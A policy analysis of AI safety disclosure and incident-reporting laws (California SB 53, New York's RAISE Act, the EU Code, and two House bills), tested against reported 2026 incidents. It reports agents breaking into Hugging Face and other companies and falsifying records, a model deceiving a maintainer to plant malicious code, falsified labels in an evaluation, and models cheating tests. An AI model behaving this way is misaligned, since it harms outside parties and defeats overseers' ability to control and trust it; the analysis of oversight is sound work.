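A large developer's transparency report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The developer doesn't have to attach the evaluator's report or name the evaluator. A system card counts as a transparency report if it includes the required information, so developers can comply by using the documents they were already publishing.

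A developer must summarise an outside evaluator's finding if it classifies the test as part of an assessment under its own framework. It can leave the finding out if the evaluator tested the released model uninvited or studied something outside the framework. Developers could easily leave out findings that a model cheats in tests, because such cheating often has no direct link to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

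The law also does not clearly require a summary to be more detailed than Anthropic's single phrase about METR's testing of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI's Astra card gave much more detail, but the law would not have required it to include AISI's comparison with the previous model.

The ban on misleading statements offers some protection, but it covers only material statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. The Attorney General might have a case if a developer quoted an evaluator's reassuring findings on such risk and suppressed alarming ones. A careful omission would be hard to prosecute, because the ban also excludes statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

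The legislature's findings declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but the law's operative sections contain no standard form. They don't require developers to report the number of test runs, the version tested, the state of the safeguards or the scoring method. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to follow industry best practice. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed.

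SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the original for five years. No official has a routine right to inspect the original, though the Attorney General could presumably seek it in a lawsuit. The rule covers only documents that the developer publishes to comply with the law. METR's November report was an evaluator's document, so when Anthropic removed evidence from it, the only duty to explain the cuts came from Anthropic's agreement with METR.

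### Models that never reach customers

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving someone the model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. METR or AISI can therefore test a model for months, and the developer's own staff can use it for just as long, without triggering any public report.

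In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to press reports. The law sets no deadline for OpenAI to publish those tests while it keeps the model in-house. If OpenAI never deploys the model, it may never have to publish a transparency report on it.

The public may learn least about the models that performed worst. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 because of test results and later released GPT-6.2 Astra, but its report on Astra need not cover those tests. Withholding a model in this situation is sensible, and a rule that punished a developer for doing so would be perverse.

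The state may learn a little more, because every three months large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If OpenAI's staff use GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI has assessed the risk, the office should receive a summary. A developer can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer notifies the office in writing. New York will allow a different schedule only if the state agrees to it.

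Developers also have some control over what counts as a new release. They must report on a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. SB 53 doesn't plainly forbid Google's policy of one full safety report per model family, although a developer that applied such a policy to a much more capable model would be taking a legal risk.

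The computing threshold creates a different gap. In 2025 OpenAI could decide for itself that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. A fixed threshold is an improvement, but it measures how much computing went into a model rather than what the model can do. If developers find ways to train dangerous models with less computing, the law will not cover those models. California's Department of Technology must advise on updating the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

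### Which incidents count

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring

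Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

There is a good reason to exempt elicited behaviour. Apollo recorded dozens of cases of false labelling in a single test environment. If each case required an incident report, the state would receive many reports about artificial situations, and a developer could avoid filing them by testing less. The drawback is that outside evaluators may be the first to discover that a model deceives its developer, and if they discover it in a test designed to find deception, nobody has to report it as an incident.

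The exemption covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception. The agents that falsified their own records during the Hugging Face attack were taking a hacking test, so on the plain wording their deception is not exempt. It is harder to tell whether the incident meets the condition about catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents had carried out a cyberattack without human direction, which is one of the routes to catastrophe that the law lists. But the falsifications were small experiments, and the attack came nowhere near 50 casualties or, on any public account, $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't define how large an increase in risk is "material", or from what baseline to measure it.

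The table applies the definitions to events from earlier sections. Apart from the state's position on Hugging Face, the entries are interpretations of the statute, not official decisions.

| Event | Closest category | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Deceiving the developer | Proof of materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Google's model enters three companies' systems | Loss of control | No known death or injury |
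| OpenAI agent opens Medicare files | Loss of control | No known death or injury |
| Mythos 5 agent deceives a software maintainer during AISI's test | Deceiving the developer | It deceived an outsider |
| Astra falsifies labels in Apollo's test | Deceiving the developer | Apollo designed the test to look for deception |

The case of the software maintainer shows that the deception category has an odd boundary, since even sustained deception can fall outside it solely because of who was deceived.

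Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original one. Wiener is defending his own work, but OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has also asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past an outsider's security and compromise the outsider's confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face case well, but it would not cover a model that deceives its own developer, or one that talks a maintainer into accepting malicious code without touching confidential data.

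The EU Code sorts incidents by the harm they cause, and some categories do not require casualties. Signatories must report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within fifteen. A break-in by a model is closer to the Code's cybersecurity category than to anything in SB 53, though a regulator would have to decide whether the Code covers an unreleased model that is being tested.

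### When the clock starts

In California a developer has 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an article for company lawyers, notes that the law does not define this word and advises companies to decide for themselves what it means. New York gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by postponing a formal decision.

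On 5 July, OpenAI staff discovered that an internal service had been compromised. If the compromise had been a reportable incident, New York's rule would have required a report by 8 July, three days before agents entered Hugging Face. California's would have allowed OpenAI until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began.

If Google's break-ins had counted as reportable, the company would have had to tell New York by 3 August at the latest and California by 15 August. It confirmed them publicly on 18 September. The reports to the states would have been confidential, so the public might not have learned of the break-ins any sooner, but officials could have asked other developers to check their records.

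The first report can also be brief. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the model was in internal use. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report. If OpenAI had filed its incomplete first account of the Hugging Face attack under this law, it could have left the account uncorrected.

Kodama and Chen describe much fuller requirements under the EU Code. Signatories must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any corrective measures.

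### What only officials see

The EU relies more than California on confidential reporting. Under the Code, a signatory sends the AI Office a model report covering its systemic risk assessment and safeguards. The report includes any available reports from independent evaluators, as far as their confidentiality terms allow. The signatory has to publish a version of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and that version can be a summary that describes the results and safeguards at a high level.

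European officials may read evaluators' findings that Californian officials have no right to demand, but the public gets roughly the same information under both systems.

The Code also expects signatories to use independent external evaluators for each new model, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than earlier ones. These evaluators should have adequate access, staff and time, and the Code recommends at least 20 business days. Apollo had three days with Astra, which OpenAI released a month after EU enforcement began. The AI Office could ask about this discrepancy, though it doesn't prove a breach, since the 20 days are a recommendation and other evaluators may have had longer.

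Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires evaluators to report anything. In both states a member of the public may report a critical safety incident, so METR or Irregular could in principle do so, though their contracts might prevent it. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent employees responsible for critical safety risks from warning the Attorney General or federal authorities, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. The EU Code is broader, because signatories promise not to retaliate against "any person", which could include a contractor, who gives the authorities information about systemic risks acquired through work for the company.

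Californian officials must keep most of what they receive confidential. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from the state's public records law. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law does not mention sharing them with other developers. Officials' use of this discretion would determine whether one company's report could prompt searches at the others, as Anthropic's contact with Irregular did in July.

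### The record so far

SB 53 requires developers to publish transparency reports on their own websites but doesn't require them to file the reports with the state, so nobody can look up how many there are. Outsiders have to collect the system cards themselves and check that each was published by the time its model was deployed. That timing can't always be checked from Google's list of model cards.

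There is also no public count of critical safety incidents. Developers and members of the public report them to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which also accepts the summaries of internal risk. From 1 January 2027 the office must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Only a handful of companies train models this large, so a useful description of an incident may identify its source, and the office will be under pressure to keep its descriptions vague. Even a bare total would be informative. A total of zero for a year with so many break-ins would show that the threshold was too high to capture them, or that developers had failed to report.

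The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early allegation of an SB 53 violation over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cyber capability. The group said OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

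The dispute shows a weakness in fining companies for breaking promises they drafted themselves. An ambiguous promise is harder to break than a clear one, so the law gives developers a reason to write vaguely. Developers can also change their promises without anyone's permission, though they must publish any materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Constantin reports that OpenAI is already rewriting its safety rules because of the Hugging Face attack. The new rules may well be stricter, but a developer could use the same procedure to weaken its rules.

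Compliance is even harder for outsiders to see in Europe. The AI Office can request information from developers, and since August it can back its requests with fines, but the requests don't have to be public. The Commission warns in its guidelines, quoted by Kodama and Chen, that developers who stay outside the Code may face more requests for information and model access. On that basis Meta should receive more requests than its competitors, but outsiders can't confirm this unless Meta or the Commission announces them.

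*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published on 10 November, describes California's SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma": governments that regulate early may entrench bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to generate the evidence first. It relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it, while government bodies verify their claims.

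The paper treats the law as a first step. It recommends that California build its capacity for evaluation, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also identifies choices that officials now have to make, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort incoming incident reports.

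California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services review incident reports, but gives it no power to test a model, interview an evaluator or demand the evidence behind a transparency report. The Attorney General can sue over a false statement, but would first need a reason to suspect it was false. Independent auditors could provide that reason if a law required developers to give them access and let them report what they found.

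Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the result: one writer to the California Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI. A fourth works at Transluce, which has an assessment agreement with OpenAI. Ziosi and her co-authors disclose all these affiliations. Few people know this field well, so a report without such links would probably have had less expertise behind it, but readers should bear these links in mind when the authors describe trust in companies as a sound starting point.

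California has since proposed going further, with recommendations released on 18 November for legislation on safety and security standards, emergency powers and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

### Measuring the effect of the law

Developers disclosed far more alarming behaviour in 2026, after SB 53 took effect, than in 2025. Other changes could also explain the increase. Models became more capable, evaluators ran harder tests, and the Hugging Face attack prompted several companies to search old records. In July and August, companies voluntarily disclosed break-ins that SB 53 did not require them to report, so those disclosures should not be counted as an effect of the law.

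The number of incident reports will be just as hard to interpret. It is the product of three quantities:

reports = incidents × share that developers detect × share of those that they report

A disclosure law aims mainly to increase the share of detected incidents that developers report. Suppose there were 10 incidents in one year, and developers detected half of them and reported 40% of those. The state would receive two reports. If there were 40 incidents the next year, and developers again detected half but reported only 20% of those, the state would receive four. Reports would have doubled even though developers had become half as likely to report the incidents they detected. California also has no comparable count from before 2026, so there will be no earlier figures to compare with its first annual report.

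The number of days between a model's release and its system card is one of the more reliable comparisons, because it doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card in 2025, and SB 53 now requires developers to publish the report by the day of deployment. If the delays disappeared after January 2026, more capable models would be unlikely to explain the change. The EU Code might explain part of it, because the same companies had been following the Code since August 2025.

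Researchers could also look for items that developers would have had little reason to include without the law, such as a written justification for each redaction. If these appeared in one developer's cards only after January 2026, the law would be the most likely cause, though their appearance would not show that the cards had become more accurate.

From 2027, a developer operating in both New York and California will have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. Because the model, event and staff will be the same, officials will be able to see more clearly whether the shorter deadline leads to more errors. Both sets of reports are confidential, so officials in the two states would have to make the comparison themselves, and New York's office doesn't have to publish its first annual report until 2028.

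## Bills that would require disclosure of test findings

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would give officials much more information than California's SB 53 does. In June Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), under which developers would report dangerous behaviour and capabilities confidentially to the Commerce Department. In July Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would make the largest developers hire licensed outside verifiers, who would report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have to publish a redacted version of the report. Neither bill had become law by the start of December.

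| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models that the Commerce Secretary designates | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for larger companies |
| Who reports | The developer | The developer, plus a licensed verifier at the largest companies |
| Deadline for incidents | 7 days, or sooner for an imminent or ongoing risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
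| Regular reports | None | A report on each new model; a verifier's report at least every six months |
| What the public gets | Nothing | Reports on models; redacted audits and verifiers' reports within 30 days |
| Use of reports against the developer | Barred, with exceptions | No bar |
| Power to stop a model | None | The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict it |
| Maximum civil penalty | $2 million a day | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
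| State laws | Left in place | No new state duties on safety disclosure, audits or incident reports |

### What developers would tell the government

Moran's bill would give a developer seven days to report after it knows, or reasonably believes, that something reportable has happened, whether or not the model has been released. For example, OpenAI would probably have had a week to tell the Commerce Department about the internal tests that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

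Even if nobody has been harmed, the bill covers behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade human oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access. It goes further than California by including deception of evaluators, since California counts deception only when the developer is the target.

The narrow exemption for tests lets a developer leave out misbehaviour only if a test designed to elicit it was the sole cause, the model was not in production deployment, and the behaviour doesn't indicate that the model would act similarly in deployment. Evaluators often can't judge whether the last condition is met. Apollo drew no firm conclusion from Astra's few false labels, yet OpenAI would have had to decide whether they indicated anything about ordinary use. A cautious company would report them, but a company reluctant to do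 so could argue that an artificial test indicates nothing about ordinary use.

The bill has no testing exemption for dangerous capabilities. If an evaluator tests a model aggressively and finds that it could seriously help someone attack critical infrastructure or build a biological weapon, the developer must report the result. For the automation of AI research, however, the bill counts only what a model does "when unprompted". That could exclude most of the research work models do now, since engineers assign it to them.

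The bill would also require developers to report near misses, in which only luck or an outsider prevented a serious incident. During AISI's July tests, only a maintainer's refusal stopped a Mythos 5 agent from planting malicious code, so Anthropic would have had to report the attempt if the code could have seriously endangered the public. AISI found the problem but would not have had to report it, because the bill applies only to developers.

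These categories could produce an enormous number of reports if read broadly. In one OpenAI test, Astra tried in 19% of runs to get round obstacles such as access errors. The bill requires the Commerce Secretary to minimise duplication and undue burden, so the department could let developers report routine cases in batches. Otherwise, officials might overlook one serious case among thousands of trivial ones.

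A report must include the date the developer discovered the problem, but not expressly the date it happened. The FRONTIER Act's incident form requires the date it happened, but not expressly the date of discovery. The Medicare case showed that officials need both dates, and either bill would let them add the missing one by regulation. Moran's bill also requires developers to send updates as they learn more, whereas California only allows them to.

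The public would not see these reports, which the bill exempts from the Freedom of Information Act and from state and local disclosure laws. The Commerce Department would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of any supplemental report. Read literally, the bill doesn't require the department to tell Congress about a first report that isn't urgent, which may be a drafting error.

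### Limits on using the reports

Developers would get unusual protection in return. No court or agency could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use its contents to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action. There are exceptions:

- agencies may use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety
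- Commerce may use it to enforce the reporting duty itself
- a developer stays liable for the underlying conduct if someone can prove the case from independent information

The first exception is hard to reconcile with the ban on regulating. If a report revealed that a model keeps escaping from its test environment, Commerce could clearly alert the intelligence agencies. But if Commerce ordered the developer to stop using the model, the developer would object that this was regulation, while Commerce would defend it as preventing a risk. Commerce would also need some other legal basis for the order, because the bill gives it no explicit power to stop a model.

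The protection doesn't extend to developers that fail to report. Each day of a continuing violation is a separate offence, so a developer that reported six weeks late could face penalties of up to $84 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Commerce could also subpoena records and testimony to check whether a developer had complied.

Moran argued that the United States has had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, backed the bill because it would inform the government without dictating how companies innovate. His description is accurate because the bill sets no safety standard, but this also means a developer could repeatedly report alarming results and still lawfully release the model.

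### Verifiers with a licence

The FRONTIER Act borrows much of SB 53's structure. Any developer that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A developer is large if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months.

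The provisions on licensed verifiers apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that roughly five companies qualify. It also welcomes the lack of a revenue minimum in the lowest tier, because a well-funded laboratory could not avoid the basic duties by having no customers.

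Even the basic duties go further than California's in several ways. The bill treats any loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, whereas SB 53 does so only if it causes death or injury. Developers would have to send officials an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. They also could not knowingly "convey a false impression" about the subjects a model's report must cover, and this rule might apply to a summary that is misleading as a whole even if every sentence in it is true. However, the bill still allows a good-faith defence, and it is hard to prove what a company knew.

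A verifier would judge whether a developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally. The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access. Apollo's current agreement with OpenAI gives Apollo much less than this. A verifier could also subcontract parts of the work to specialists, such as a biosecurity group for the biology tests.

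The procedure after each assessment runs to a fixed timetable:

1. The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer simultaneously, so the developer can't revise the findings before officials see them.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
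4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends officials its response with the opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The developer has to publish the verifier's report, which could reveal a serious weakness, but not the verifier's later opinion on whether the repair would work.

A larger gap concerns findings made between regular reports. If new evidence overturns an earlier favourable conclusion, the verifier has seven days to send a supplemental report to the government and the developer. The publication clause covers only regular reports, so the public might not learn of the change until the next one. That could take about seven months if the verifier had just finished a regular report.

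Developers may redact trade secrets, security details and a few other kinds of information, but only as far as reasonably necessary, and they must describe and justify each redaction. If the federal Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has signed up to receive reports, thinks a redaction is excessive, the Commerce official in charge must review it within 30 days. This would let officials overrule redactions like those Anthropic made to METR's November report.

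### What a verifier would have to decide

Under the standard for these judgements, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Cotra's objection to the word "audit" applies especially strongly here, because a verifier would need to estimate economic and scientific benefits as well as risks that nobody has settled methods for measuring. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

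The bill gives verifiers a reason to warn of problems when in doubt. The government must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes. A verifier that keeps its licence is immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. Losing the licence would therefore usually be a greater threat than being sued. But developers choose their verifier, and one known for harsh reports might find fewer clients.

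If a verifier decides that a model's poor safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary makes a new finding. Wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

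The bill would also bar the rest of the executive branch, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face probably wouldn't justify an order, because the bill keeps SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophe.

Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have to hire a verifier starting one year after Commerce first licensed one with capacity to take on the work. If the rules took the full 180 days, no developer would have to hire a verifier until about 18 months after the bill became law.

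Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and a cosponsor, cited the July escape from OpenAI's test environment in support of the bill. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Trahan, she said it was exactly the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But under the bill, developers would report incidents confidentially, and Congress would get only anonymised totals, starting in 2028. The bill would make such an incident public only if a verifier mentioned it and the passage was not redacted.

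### Narrower bills

Moran also co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have 15 days to tell the Homeland Security Department about an incident, and the department could order them to slow or shut down a system. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover it. The testing exclusion would also leave out most of what outside evaluators find.

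In September, four senators proposed a law that would require disclosure to a wider public. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce it. According to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*, developers would have to disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and what they do to prevent misuse or dangerous operation. They would have to update this information with each new model or substantial change. In an earlier letter published by the Office of Sen. Britt, the same senators called system cards the closest thing AI models have to nutrition labels.

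As described, the bill would require a list of safeguards but not evidence that they work. OpenAI could comply by explaining how it keeps agents within their permissions, without disclosing AISI's finding on how often Astra exceeded them. The bill does cover open models. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* describes a House bill with a similar purpose that would seek documentation of testing before release but exempt "fully open-source" models.

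OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved towards supporting mandatory outside checks. In September OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for third-party audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI could still oppose the rest of the act, possibly including emergency orders. In November Anthropic's chief executive proposed a testing requirement that is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to Moran's bill. Until Congress acts, the government depends on agreements such as the voluntary pre-release access in President Trump's June order.

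Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and allied organisations argued in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September that disclosure alone will keep falling short (ARI, 2026). They want binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Of the two House bills, the FRONTIER Act combines information collection with a standard and a power to suspend, while Moran's bill includes neither.

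### The dispute over state law

The hardest argument about the FRONTIER Act is over pre-emption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws. The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in safety disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place rules that protect children from AI systems, as well as general consumer and privacy laws that place no duties on model development.

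The sponsors seem to intend the bill to override existing state laws, although the word "new" could be read to spare them. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would override. It calls this a bold bet when the federal version might itself fail in court.

Obernolte says the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Their concern about duplication is reasonable, since New York and California will soon require separate reports of the same incident on different deadlines. A single federal report within 72 hours would be simpler, and faster than California's.

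State lawmakers object to losing the ability to act first. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have frozen state AI laws for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that they warned the industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

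The FRONTIER Act's rules are stricter than SB 53's in most respects, so the strongest objections to the bill concern its timing and later effects. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, called it the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements are ready. The clause pre-empting state laws has no delayed start, while the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year after enactment. During that year, developers could be subject to neither California's framework rules nor the federal ones.

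The bill would also prevent states from correcting a federal threshold that becomes outdated. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes the power to adjust thresholds as a way to reach developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but the bill would only let officials raise the thresholds. If a developer trained a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, neither Commerce nor a state could extend these duties to that developer, so Congress would have to amend the law.

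The LessWrong post also points out that the FRONTIER Act lacks the earlier draft's protections for whistleblowers, although any member of the public could use the Act's incident channel. California's own protections for employees might survive, because the pre-emption clause concerns disclosures and reports by developers, but a court would have to decide.

### Prospects in the new Congress

The bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

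In late November, Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation in time, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The legislation it describes would give CAISI $100 million a year. The FRONTIER Act does not provide that funding, so he may have meant the broader Great American AI Act.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises Politico reporting that Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, cover more safety incidents, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. She published an outline on 19 November but had not released bill text a week later.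 Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is writing a testing, auditing and disclosure bill and says he would reject any bill that stops states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

Moran will be in the minority, but he co-chairs a new bipartisan AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members. His bill does not pre-empt state laws, which could make it easier to attach to a Democratic package.

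The main obstacle to these bills is a lack of votes. Democrats hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, which leaves them four senators short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster and well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), there is interest in both parties, but divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. In February the White House told a Utah legislator it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill resembling SB 53. That may reflect hostility to state regulation more than to disclosure, so it is weak evidence of how Trump would treat a federal bill.

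### Four findings under three laws

The table applies SB 53 and the two House bills to four findings from earlier sections. Its answers are interpretations of the texts. Apart from California's position on the Hugging Face attack, no official has ruled on them, and both House bills leave important details to regulations.

| Finding | SB 53 | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra attacks simulated targets outside its task | Not an incident; a summary at release if the test is part of OpenAI's catastrophic risk assessment | Probably reportable within 7 days | Probably not an incident; a verifier could report it |
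| A model cheats in a cyber test | Usually nothing | Reportable if it attacks the testing system or deceives the evaluator; unclear if it only looks up an answer | Usually not an incident; a verifier could report it |
| A model recognises that it is in a test | Nothing, unless the developer includes it in a risk assessment | Not reportable by itself | Not an incident; a verifier should report it if it limits the assessment |
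| A model in a test breaks into a real company | Not an incident without death or injury | Reportable within 7 days | Probably an incident, reportable within 72 hours |

Whether Moran's bill would require disclosure of the simulated attacks depends on its exemption for elicited behaviour. AISI built its scenarios to see whether Astra would go out of scope, so OpenAI could claim the exemption if the behaviour gave no indication of how Astra would act in deployment. That claim would be hard to defend because other models had recently acted against real people in similar conditions. But those cases also came from tests, and OpenAI could point out that clearer instructions nearly eliminated the attacks.

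Under Moran's bill, it would be easier to report cheating than to leave it out, at least in serious cases. AISI designed its cyber tests to measure skill, so the exemption for tests meant to elicit misbehaviour wouldn't apply. An agent that attacks the scoring system is seeking unauthorised access. One that searches the web for a solution has broken a rule of the test, but may not have bypassed a "safeguard" in a way that matters to public safety.

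Rules built around incidents can miss evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises a test has not deceived anyone, even if its awareness makes the results less reliable. The FRONTIER Act handles this best. It would require a verifier to describe anything that limits its ability to assess the developer's framework thoroughly, and would require the developer to publish that description, subject to redaction. Moran's bill would apply only if the model acted on its suspicion, for example by deliberately doing badly.

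The break-ins are the clearest case, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer might argue that a model pursuing its assigned task is still under control. If Google's break-ins counted, the company would have had to tell the federal government about them by 3 August at the latest under the FRONTIER Act and by 7 August under Moran's bill, at least six weeks before it disclosed them publicly.

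OpenAI's case could have come to light much earlier. Moran's bill would arguably have required a report by early June on the unauthorised internet access that one team noticed in late May, about five weeks before agents entered Hugging Face. But neither bill specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's, which was unclear at OpenAI.

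## What a standard report would contain

In June 2026 METR tested how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and published three estimates: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The model had cheated so often that the estimate depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating. METR (2026) did not consider any of them a robust measurement. If a disclosure rule required only "the result", OpenAI could have published whichever figure it preferred.

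### One test with three answers

Each figure is a time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks and compares its success rate with the time a skilled person needs for each one. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. The 50% time horizon is the length of task the model completes half the time.

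To find it, METR fits a curve to the results. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall as tasks get longer, roughly as

odds = (*h* / *t*)^*b*,

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *b* measures how steeply success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the model is as likely to succeed as to fail.

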